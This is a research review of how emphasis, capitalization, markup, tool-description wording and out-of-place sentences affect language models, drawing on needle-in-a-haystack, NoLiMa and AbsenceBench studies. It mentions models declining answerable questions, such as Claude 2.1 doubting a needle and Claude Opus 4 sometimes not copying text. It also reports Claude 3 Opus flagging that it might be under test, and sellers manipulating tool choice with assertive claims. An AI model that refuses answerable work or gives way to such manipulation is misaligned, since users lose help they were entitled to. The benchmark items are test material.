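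In both studies, the method marked text after the question was known. A policy writer has to mark text before anyone asks a question, and may highlight a deadline when the reader needs an exception. Misplaced emphasis can be harmful. *HoT* (2025) had models repeat a question with tags around the key facts and then tag the matching facts in their answers. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points when the tags in the prompt's worked examples were scrambled.

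Studies of how emphasis affects human readers have had mixed results. *Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading* (Mason, Ronconi and colleagues, 2024) compared 170 students who read a text with ready-made highlighting, highlighted it themselves or read it without any. Neither kind of highlighting improved comprehension overall, or the ability to apply the material elsewhere. Ready-made highlighting did help with literal comprehension among students who were better at resisting automatic answers, and the paper cites an earlier meta-analysis in which it improved both memory and comprehension. In *Typographic Cueing on Screen* (Dyson and Gregory, 2002), red type helped people recall an incidental detail when it covered only the relevant phrase, but putting the whole sentence in red could make overall recall worse.

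### The case for leaving emphasis out

Maloo would reply that a test of unprompted recognition must not point out what the model is supposed to recognize. Telling a model to look for hidden motives would only test whether it can follow instructions, and highlighting the consultant's commission is a weaker form of the same help.

Maloo cares about realism too. Of KWBench's 223 tasks, 185 come from real professional incidents, and practitioners checked that the scenarios were true to life. Maloo describes the files as the same raw inputs a practitioner would receive. That may not be quite accurate after hardening, since a practitioner whose file contained a highlighted line would have seen the highlighting.

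How much this matters depends on who wrote the document. A safety manual's author wants readers to notice the most important rules, so the marks are usually worth following. A consultant who wants to sell a second phase has no reason to highlight the commission and might highlight the expected savings instead. In a realistic version of that file, the emphasis would be a distractor. The argument from realism is therefore strongest for policy documents, which Zhao and colleagues studied, and weakest where author and reader have conflicting interests, as in many KWBench tasks.

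The two sides also want to measure different abilities. Zhao and colleagues test whether a model can recover the priorities an author has expressed, while Maloo tests whether it can identify what matters when nobody has marked it. A model that trusted every red line could do well on the policy documents and still miss the consultant's conflict of interest, while one that ignored formatting might spot the conflict but overlook which safety rules the company had singled out. A company that wants a model to apply its own safety manual should therefore test it with the original formatting. If the model will also review other people's sales proposals, the company needs to know how it performs when the important line is unmarked or the seller has highlighted something else.

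## Does emphatic form change answers, or only attention?

The policy-document test could not show whether emphasis changes how a model answers other questions. A tester can find out by changing only how one part of the text looks and checking whether the answer changes.

### Changing only the letter case

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* changed only the case of the letters in ordinary test questions. The experimenters set the case of the correct answer and the surrounding text separately, which gave fifteen schemes.

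Two of the three text tests, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, are multiple-choice, so the emphasis was on the correct option. The questions in the third, SQuADv2, are each about a short passage, and the emphasis was on the words in the passage that answer the question. Nine of the thirteen models, including two reasoning models, were tested on text. The other four read images and were given a different test.

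The study measured the share of a model's attention weight that went to the correct answer, leaving out special tokens that act as attention sinks. The table below shows the changes from normal text for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it examined most closely. The accuracy column averages the three tests.

| Correct answer | Rest of the text | Attention on the answer (points) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
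| CAPITALS | Unchanged | +2.06 | +1.3 |
| CAPITALS | lowercase | +2.05 | +1.9 |
| CAPITALS | aLtErNaTiNg | +1.59 | +0.5 |
| aLtErNaTiNg | Unchanged | +2.77 | −2.8 |
| aLtErNaTiNg | CAPITALS | +2.44 | −2.9 |
| CAPITALS | CAPITALS | +1.16 | +0.8 |
| lowercase | CAPITALS | Under +0.4 | −1.3 |

Two points may sound small, but the answer normally received only about 4% of the attention, so capitals raised its share by roughly half.

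Alternating case drew the most attention and lowered accuracy. The two schemes in the table that put the most attention on the correct answer have the worst scores, so attention alone does not decide the answer. The other ordinary models behaved similarly. Averaged over the three tests, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.95 points when the correct answer was in capitals and lost 13.96 when it was in alternating case, the largest gain and the largest loss in the study.

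The most likely reason is that alternating case makes words harder for a model to recognize. A model's vocabulary contains "running" as a single token, but "RuNnInG" splits into about five. The study also compared the model's internal state for each altered text with its state for the normal text, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.50 with capitals and 0.34 with alternating case, so alternating case apparently drew more attention to the answer while preserving less of its meaning.

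### Standing out or being in capitals

The models responded differently to a lowercase phrase in a page of capitals than to a capitalized phrase in a lowercase page, although the two stand out equally by the usual definition of salience. In the last row of the table, only the correct answer was in lowercase, yet it gained hardly any attention and accuracy fell.

A side experiment had the same result. The experimenters gave 500 bland sentences to Qwen2.5-7B and asked which single word in each had received its primary focus. The model named the word the experimenters had chosen 12.6% of the time in normal text, 93.0% when only that word was in capitals, and 9.0% when that word was in lowercase and everything else was in capitals. A model's report of its own focus is weak evidence about its internal workings, but it shows which words the model picks out when asked.

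So these models seem to have learned that capitals mean emphasis, not a general sensitivity to whatever is different. This matters for Maloo's hardening rule because three of its four kinds of cue (the isolated note, the lone fact and the odd texture) rely on difference from their surroundings. Letter case is only one kind of form, so the casing results don't show that models ignore such differences. But they do make it risky to assume that anything a human reader would notice also stands out to a model.

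In SQuADv2 passages, contrast with the surrounding text hardly mattered, even for attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer's share of attention rose from 2.9% to 5.6% when only the answer was capitalized, and to 5.5% when the whole text was capitalized. Most of the other models show the same pattern.

### How far capitals can inflate a score

The experimenters emphasized the right answer because they knew what it was. They did this to isolate the effect of letter case, but it also means that their accuracy gains measure something a benchmark author should worry about, which is how much a model's score rises when the formatting points to the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the right option was in capitals and the rest of the text was unchanged:

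| Model | MMLU-Pro: normal | MMLU-Pro: capitals | ARC: normal | ARC: capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.5 | 17.3 | 47.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.9 | 32.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 | 30.0 | 71.8 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8 | 44.6 | 75.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 40.9 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 44.2 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 61.1 | 94.0 | 95.7 |

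Putting the right option in capitals raised every model's score, but by very different amounts, so it also changed the ranking. On normal MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen2.5-7B is about nine points ahead of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the right option in capitals, it is behind both. A benchmark that leaked answers this way would be worse than one that was too easy, because it would favor the models that respond most to capitals.

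Even so, the models used only a small part of the information in the formatting. Always choosing the option in capitals would have scored 100%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 44%.

The gain nearly vanished on SQuADv2, whose passages resemble a benchmark document more closely than a list of options does. Averaged over the seven models, putting the answer in capitals added 8.3 points on MMLU-Pro, 6.7 on ARC and 1.2 on SQuADv2, where the score measures how far the model's wording overlaps with the correct answer. Capitalizing the first letter of every word in the SQuADv2 input added 0.9. The size of the steps between scores suggests that the study used fewer than 120 SQuADv2 questions, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. On a coding test, putting the target in capitals raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 11.9% to as much as 17.0%, but so did putting the entire input in lowercase.

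SQuADv2 questions specify what to look for, which may partly explain the difference. A model asked when a treaty was signed can search the passage for a date, whether or not the date is in capitals. Capitals may help more when the question doesn't specify what to look for, as with the consultant's commission, but the study did not test any such task.

It also never tested questions in which a wrong option was the only one in capitals. Such a test would show whether capitals lead the models to examine an option more carefully or simply to choose it. If they examine it more carefully, capitalizing a wrong option should do little harm. If they simply choose it, capitalizing a wrong option should lower accuracy by about as much as capitalizing the right one raises it. Li and colleagues' argument for paired questions applies here unchanged.

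### Whether reasoning models ignore capitals

The seven ordinary models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. The effect persisted even in the largest of the seven, which gained 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro. The leading models also reason before they answer, so the study's finding about reasoning models may be its most important one for current benchmarks.

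The two reasoning models in the text tests, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, were almost insensitive to letter case. Attention on the answer rose by at most 0.23 points, and average accuracy mostly changed by less than half a point. The paper's explanation is that written reasoning buffers the models against the effect of letter case.

The accuracy figures can't support this conclusion, because both models scored close to zero even on the unaltered questions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 3.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and gpt-oss-20B 0.3%. On ARC, where most questions have four options and guessing should give about 25%, they scored 6.8% and 0.9%. The models probably ran out of space before finishing their reasoning, or gave their answers in a form that the grader did not recognize. Scores this low have almost no room to fall, and they won't rise if the grader gets no answer it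 can recognize.

The experimenters recorded attention before the model wrote its first word, so any difference they found in the reasoning models existed before the reasoning began. The reasoning models' shifts were also small partly because the answer's share of attention was small to begin with. On ARC, capitals raised that share from about 0.6% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an increase of about half, and from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, an increase of about a third. The reasoning model's proportional increase was at least as large, though rounding makes its figures rough.

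The paper reports that, in models that read images, unusual letter case in the written description drew attention away from the image. The shift was largest in the two reasoning models, the opposite of what would be expected if reasoning protected against the effect. It therefore remains unknown whether a line in capitals would mislead or help a reasoning model that is working properly.

### Marks around whole passages

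Research on emphasis in prompts predates the casing study. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) tested reading comprehension in models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2. They put asterisks, quotation marks or tags such as "<mark>" around the question, the passage or both. They also tried changing the attention weights directly. Average accuracy across the main experiments was 43.2% without emphasis and 47.3% with it.

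The marks probably helped by showing the model where the passage ended. They surrounded the whole passage, so they could not have helped the model find the relevant sentence. Early models mostly continued whatever text they received, so if the passage came last, a model might write more of it instead of answering. Results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fit this explanation. When the passage came after the question, tags around the passage raised accuracy from 28.4% to 53.4%. When the question came last, the same tags raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 60.8%.

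Some marks lowered scores. Asterisks around the passage lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's score from 46.3% to 31.6% on one dataset, and tags around the question lowered the larger model's score from 58.6% to 49.4% when the question came last.

Two years before the casing study, Shaier and colleagues also found no clear link between attention and accuracy. In GPT-2 Large, replacing the asterisks around the passage with quotation marks more than doubled the average attention on the passage, but accuracy fell from 44.9% to 41.2%. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the same change raised attention by a similar amount, and accuracy rose too.

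### Instructions set out as reminders

Emphasis seems to have a stronger effect on instructions. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, studied formatting instructions such as "use all capital letters" or "end with this exact phrase", which a program can check. In the embedded version, the instruction was part of an ordinary writing request, and Mittal added a second task after it, such as a trivia question or some arithmetic. In the reminder version, the instruction stood at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and the prompt ended by telling the model to remember it. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction, embedded first and then as a reminder:

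| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| A news article to summarize | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

These models are much larger than those in the casing study. The reasoning model o4-mini gained the most on average, at 17.7 points, so reasoning models can evidently respond to how a prompt presents something.

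But the two versions also differed in how much they asked the model to do. The embedded prompt asked it to write something, such as an article, and then do the added task. The reminder prompt dropped the writing and kept only the formatting instruction and the added task. When the added task was a trivia question, for example, the average response was less than half as long, which gave the model fewer chances to break the formatting instruction. This may be why the reminder version usually beat even the prompts with no added task. Mittal acknowledges that the experiment changed several things at once without testing them separately.

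A second experiment came closer to doing so. Its prompts combined one to five formatting instructions, with or without the closing reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that followed every instruction by an average of 5.8 points in o4-mini, 2.5 in Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 in DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect in individual conditions, each with only ten prompts, ranged from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 25. The reminder by itself therefore explains little of the first result, at least when there are several instructions. The heading or the missing writing task must account for much of the rest.

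Other work on prompt layout also finds that its effects vary by model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, up to 160 rules at once and varied their format and placement. With 160 rules, changing the placement helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

An instruction also differs from a fact in a document. The user wants the model to follow the instruction, so a reminder can only point the model toward the right behavior. But a fact under an "IMPORTANT" heading in a contract may or may not be relevant to the question.

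### A notes file in markup

Layout can also change what a model writes about, even when nobody meant it as emphasis. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, describe a system that drafts bids for public contracts. For each bid, the system reads notes on how to position the company and which product to offer. They ran the system once with the notes in prose and once with the same content in nested XML, which puts each item between labeled tags. The first tags in the XML version named the organization requesting the bid.

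A judge model checked whether answers responded to the requirement or merely restated it. Of 31 answers, 23 responded to it when the notes were in prose, but only 15 did when the notes were in XML. With XML notes, the share of text that restated the requirement rose from 17.6% to 25.0%, and the number of faulty answers that opened with the requesting organization as the subject, as in "the agency requires a mechanism that...", more than doubled. Yu and colleagues argue that the tags made the organization the most prominent thing in the notes, so the model tended to start its sentences with it.

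This is the clearest example here of layout changing the content of an answer and not just its accuracy, but it is one comparison on one bid. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the answers, and Yu and colleagues call a difference of this size suggestive. They also didn't test a version of the XML with the organization's name further down, which would have shown whether the name's prominence or the markup itself caused the problem.

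Advice from developers suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting instructions, context and input in separate tags to reduce misinterpretation. The two are compatible if tags help a model to find things. Yu et al. report that markup made their system better at reading documents. The share of colleagues' comments that it matched to the right question, or to any question, rose from 61% to 97.8%. But the same change also replaced an exact matching rule with a model's judgment, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the markup.

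They noticed a related effect with prohibitions. When the prompt prohibited a certain adjective, the model used it more over successive attempts, from 11 times to 18 and then 29. Of the 26 faulty openings that remained, 25 were of two kinds that the prompt warned against, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt named those two kinds for the very reason that they were left over from earlier fixes. The increase in the adjective is stronger evidence, though it concerns a single word in a system that was changing in other ways at the same time.

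### Assertive wording

The fourth way to emphasize something is to say that it matters. The best evidence on this comes from tools, the outside programs that a model can call to look something up or carry out an action. A model chooses among tools by reading a short description of each. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two identical tools, and added a sentence to the description of one of them. Models tend to prefer whichever tool comes first, so the experimenters ran each of the 258 requests in both orders. The table shows how many times as often the models correctly used the tool with the added sentence:

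| Added sentence | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "This function should be called whenever possible." | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "This is the most effective function for this purpose." | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both claims in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| "Developed by Google." | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are a control for the small change in form that comes from adding a sentence to the end of a description. In Qwen2.5-7B, the added sentence had no effect when it gave the number of users or the developer, so the large effects came from what the sentence claimed.

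Changing the tone had even less effect. Across ten models, including o4-mini, a description in a professional tone beat the original by 46.6% to 44.0%, and one in a casual tone beat it by 46.5% to 43.9%. Assertive claims, by contrast, won by 81.8% to 7.3%. In the terms of the car-wash debate, their advantage comes mostly from strong content rather than strong form.

The choice was also harmless, because both tools did the same thing, and the share of requests that the models handled correctly barely changed. A claim to be the best tool is a sensible tiebreaker when there is no other difference. Faghih and colleagues fairly call the effect exploitable, since a seller could make that claim about anything. But a model might still reject a tool described as the best if it were worse than the alternative, and this experiment did not test that.

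Ordinary rewording can have large effects too. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) gave three small models three descriptions of the same tool. On one set of tasks, Phi-4 used the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of cases depending on the description, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 79% and 87%. A study of a word like "notably" would therefore need several neutral rewordings for comparison, because any edit could cause a change that looks like an effect of emphasis.

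Anthropic's prompting guide, as quoted in *Prompt Engineering Gaps* (2026), warns that forceful phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too often. People had added such phrases because earlier models used tools too rarely, and the guide recommends toning them down. The quoted passage gives no figures, and its advice concerns instructions from the user or developer, which newer models are supposed to take seriously.

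Apparently no published experiment has tested whether adding "notably", "crucially" or "important" to a fact inside a document changes a model's answer to a question about the document. Such words fall somewhere between the cases above. Unlike the tool descriptions, "Notably, the consultant earns 8% of any follow-on contract" doesn't tell the model to do anything, but it does contain the writer's opinion that the commission matters. A tester could easily run the experiment by leaving the commission in the middle of its paragraph and comparing how often models warn of a conflict of interest when "notably" is added to the commission, to the travel costs, or to neither. If the word draws attention to its sentence, warnings should become more common when it is added to the commission and perhaps less common when it is added to the travel costs. If models disregard the word, all three versions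 should give about the same result.

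## Is a sentence that does not fit its surroundings easier to find?

An item can also stand out because of its subject. A remark about sandwiches stands out in an essay about startups, even if its type and tone match the rest. If models find such a remark more easily than one that fits in, an author who inserts a clue into a finished document may make the test too easy. Most of the evidence comes from needle tests, which insert a fact (the needle) into a longer text (the haystack).

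### The original needle

Gregory Kamradt published the best-known version, *Needle In A Haystack*, in November 2023. The haystack consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, many of them about startups. The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model had to answer the question "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?" Kamradt varied the length of the haystack and the position of the needle.

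This needle was easy to find because it had nothing to do with the essays around it and repeated most of the words in the question. Only the mismatch with the essays is salience. Whether or not a sentence fits its surroundings, it can share many words with the question or none.

Early models often failed the test anyway. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-4's recall declined in texts longer than about 64,000 tokens, while later models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1 scored 99% or more. By July 2026 even small models could pass. *LeRoPE* (2026) compared models with 2.5 billion parameters and left out the single-needle version because all of them had mastered it, at least at the lengths they were trained on. Scores this high can't show whether a model relied on the mismatch, the shared words or both.

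Newer models may also have seen Kamradt's needle in training. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) therefore uses a random string of characters as the needle and asks for "the magic word". A model can't have memorized a random string, but the string probably stands out from ordinary prose even more than Kamradt's sentence about a sandwich did.

### Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus

Claude 2.1 scored only 27% on Kamradt's test, often replying that the essays did not give a definitive answer. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* attributes the low score to the needle's poor fit with the essays. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid claims that a document didn't support, and believed this had made it reluctant to rely on a single out-of-place sentence. When Anthropic inserted a line declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into a US spending bill, the model detected the line but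 was similarly reluctant to treat the holiday as real.

Beginning the model's answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised the score from 27% to 98%, so the model had evidently been able to find the needle even without this change.

Anthropic also tested a sentence that already belonged in the text, a line in one of Graham's essays about taking a snapshot of his company's website a few hours before Yahoo announced that it was buying the company. Anthropic shuffled the essays so that this line appeared at different positions. It reports that Claude 2.1 answered a question about the line correctly at every position without the fix, and scored between 90% and 95% with it. Anthropic calls this an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect result without the fix.

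The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* treated the failure as a problem with information in the middle of long texts. The Yahoo result suggests that position wasn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that the poor fit explains the failure. The Yahoo question repeated a long phrase from the essay word for word, whereas Kamradt asked for the most "fun" thing to do and the needle named the "best" thing, which a cautious model might reasonably treat as different. The Yahoo essay may also have been in Claude 2.1's training data. A fairer comparison would have kept the sandwich sentence and its question and changed only the haystack, for example to a guide to San Francisco.

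If Anthropic's explanation is right, this conspicuous clue lowered the score because the model treated its poor fit with the surrounding text as a sign that it was unreliable.

In a March 2024 test of Claude 3 Opus, the needle was a claim, attributed to an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association", that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese are the most delicious pizza topping. The haystack was about programming, startups and finding enjoyable work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* quotes the model's reply, which gave the needle correctly and called it "very out of place". The reply also suggested that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention.

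In a post covered by Entrepreneur, Alex Albert of Anthropic called this "meta-awareness". The reply began with almost the same words that Anthropic had used to fix Claude 2.1, so the test may have included that fix. Without it, a model this suspicious of the needle might have declined to answer.

### Unrelated needles in two haystacks

The most direct test of fit is in *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), which evaluated 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its publisher, Chroma, sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. Chroma therefore benefits if people believe that long inputs cause problems, though it published the code for its experiments.

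They used two haystacks, Graham's essays and a collection of research papers, and wrote a question and eight possible needles for each. The essay question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The paper question asked which fast reranker, a program that reorders search results, was preferred for scientific subjects. They then put each set of needles into both haystacks.

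To measure how well a needle fitted, they used embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They found the five passages in the haystack that were most similar to the needle and averaged their similarity scores. They repeated this with five embedding models. A higher score means that the needle blends in better:

| Haystack | Essay needles | Paper needles | Difference in similarity |
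|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | 0.161 |
| Papers | 0.394 | 0.654 | 0.260 |

Models did significantly better with the unrelated paper needles than with the essay needles when searching the essays, but about equally well with both sets when searching the papers. Hong and colleagues conclude that fit doesn't have a uniform effect and that two haystacks are too few to generalize from. The result is especially puzzling because the difference in fit was larger in the papers, where it seemed not to matter.

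The two results can be reconciled, though, if the paper needles were easier to find in general, which they may have been. Let $a$ be this general advantage and $b$ the advantage of being unrelated to the haystack. In the essays, the paper needles have both advantages, so they lead by $a + b$. In the papers, the essay needles are the unrelated ones, so the paper needles lead by only $a - b$. If $a$ and $b$ are about equal, the paper needles will be well ahead in the essays and level in the papers, which is what happened.

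The paper needles were somewhat closer in meaning to their question, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.83, compared with 0.45 to 0.78 for the essay needles. Hong and colleagues found that needles closer to the question are easier to find, especially in long texts. Their results are therefore compatible with a consistent benefit from not fitting the surrounding text. But this reasoning assumes that the two advantages add together, and it doesn't explain why an unrelated needle is easier to find.

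### Shuffling the haystack

Hong and colleagues also shuffled the sentences of each haystack. They reasoned that a needle should be noticeable in a coherent essay because it interrupts the argument. In a shuffled haystack every sentence is out of place, so the needle should be harder to find.

Averaged over the 18 models, performance was better in the shuffled haystacks than in the unshuffled ones for every combination of needle and haystack. A break in the flow of ideas therefore doesn't seem to help a model find a needle. Hong and colleagues suggest that the structure of a text may affect how a model distributes its attention, but they didn't test this. There appears to be no replication from 2026, so it isn't clear whether newer models behave the same way.

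Another of their experiments contained an even more conspicuous item. They asked models to make an exact copy of a text of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated one word, such as "apple", except in one place, where it had a different word, such as "apples". All the models became less accurate as the text got longer, and they were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning. Claude Opus 4 sometimes pointed out the odd word and asked whether to correct it. In 2.89% of attempts, it didn't copy the text at all.

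A model can therefore notice an odd item without handling it correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether the oddness helped or hurt, because it didn't test the same word among many different words.

### A needle that shares no words with the question

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the other advantage of Kamradt's needle, the words it shares with the question. Its 58 pairs of needles and questions are connected only by meaning. In one needle, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. The harder question of who has been to Saxony also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

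In Kamradt's test, about 90% of the words in the question also occur in the needle, compared with about 7% in NoLiMa. NoLiMa's haystacks are made of short extracts from ten books. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences from them that resembled the key words of a question or suggested a wrong answer. They ran 7,540 tests at each length, using 26 needle positions in five haystacks.

They calculated a base score from each model's best results on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, which shows how well it can answer when there is little to search through. The table compares this with its accuracy on longer texts:

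| Model | Base score | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.4% | 68.2% | 48.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4% | 64.7% | 41.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 61.7% | 29.8% | Not tested |
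| Llama 4 Scout | 81.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main experiment fell below half their base score. Reasoning models also did worse. On the ten hardest pairs, o1 fell from 99.9% to 31.1%, although a limit of 1,536 tokens on its reasoning and answer combined may have lowered its score.

These models are old now, and there seem to be no published NoLiMa scores for the leading models of late 2026. Small models still do badly on it. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.7% to 17.2%. On an ordinary question-answering task in the same experiments, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

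### Shared words and outside knowledge

NoLiMa's needles stand out from the haystack. Most begin with a lead-in such as "Actually," to separate them from the preceding text, and a line break follows each one. The name in each needle appears nowhere else in the haystack. Models did not find these needles easily, which suggests that standing out is not enough.

An additional experiment with Llama 3.3 70B shows how much the shared words matter. Modarressi and colleagues kept the needles but changed the questions. A direct question used the needle's own key word, for example by asking about the Semper Opera House instead of Dresden. A multiple-choice question kept the original wording but offered four names, one from the needle and three from the haystack:

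| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One step of association | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One step, with four names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two steps of association | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two steps, with four names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The haystack was the same in every row, so the needle was equally conspicuous in each, and the differences must come from the questions. When the question was direct, the model had almost no trouble with a text of 32,000 tokens.

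Hong and colleagues object that NoLiMa tests two abilities at once. By their count, 72.4% of its pairs need outside knowledge, such as where a museum is, so a failure might reflect missing knowledge instead of a failed search. However, the high base scores show that the models knew most of the facts. The multiple-choice results also weigh against the objection. The model still had to connect the opera house with Saxony, but its accuracy at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 87.2% when it had four names to look up. Guessing among four names would give 25%, so luck may explain some of the gain, but not most of it.

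The knowledge may still matter, because a model may be able to connect two facts when it sees them side by side but not while searching a long text. Consultants' contracts and personnel files pose the same problem, since the line that answers a request seldom repeats its words.

Shared words can also mislead a model. Modarressi and colleagues added a distractor sentence to the haystack that said only, for example, that there was an article about Dresden in the newspaper. This reduced the text length up to which GPT-4o stayed above 85% of its base score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

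*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the NoLiMa method to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle as evidence. The citation can show whether the model found the needle or guessed the right name.

### Rivals in the haystack

An unrelated needle may be easier to find because the haystack contains nothing else that could answer the question, not because the needle looks odd. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, offer a simple mathematical model of how this could work. The model assigns every passage a score for how well it matches the question. The needle fails if even one rival scores high enough to crowd it out. If each of $N$ rivals has a probability $q$ of staying below that level, accuracy can be at most

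$$a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,q^N$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy that a language model could reach without using the needle.

Suppose that $a_0$ is zero and $q$ is 0.9999, so any single rival has little effect. With 1,000 rivals, accuracy can reach 90%, but with 10,000 it can't exceed 37%. The limit depends on how many passages could plausibly be mistaken for the answer, not on the length of the text. If only 100 of the 10,000 passages are real rivals, the limit is 99%. Putting a needle about rerankers into essays about startups would reduce the number of rivals in this way.

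The formula assumes that the rivals are independent and that attention is a single step, assumptions that real models don't satisfy. Ghaffari and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not an explanation of every failure. They also tested three models on texts of a fixed length with different kinds of decoy. Decoys in the same format as the target lowered accuracy the most.

Hong and colleagues found something similar when they added distractors that resembled the needle to their haystacks. The needle said that the best writing tip from a classmate was to write every week. One distractor gave a tip from a professor, and another gave a tip the author no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered performance and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. The needle was unchanged but was no longer the only writing tip in the text. Claude models tended to respond that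 they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Rivals can't explain the shuffling result, since a shuffled haystack contains the same sentences as before. But adding rivals may make a needle test harder. *T-Search* (2026), which presents a system for difficult searches with its own test questions, notes that an isolated document can be easy to find from a distinctive clue. It therefore looks for similar documents that don't contain the answer, and drops any question that has too few good ones.

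### Missing items

Some clues can't stand out because they are absences, like the missing procurement contact in KWBench's sales task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find such gaps under easy conditions. They gave each model an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

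Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the highest average F1, at 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3% without it. Mixtral-8x7B scored 14.7%, despite a perfect score on a needle test of the same length. Reasoning raised scores by 7.9% on average, but the models wrote almost three times as much text as the document contained, possibly because they were reconstructing the whole document to find the gaps.

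To compare omissions with insertions, Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter to poems and code, then asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when the task was to find omissions.

The inserted lines in this comparison were out of place, while the omitted lines were ordinary lines of the poem or program. Some of the difference may therefore come from how conspicuous the insertions were rather than from their presence. Inserting lines by the same poet would have separated the two effects.

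Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible, because a gap contains no token that could receive attention. They tested this by marking each gap with either the words "missing line" in a tag or a row of ten underscores. Average F1 rose in all three models:

| Model | No mark | Underscores | "Missing line" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
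| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

The gains fit the explanation but don't confirm it. A mark gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too. GPT-4.1-mini still missed many of the lines when the gaps were marked.

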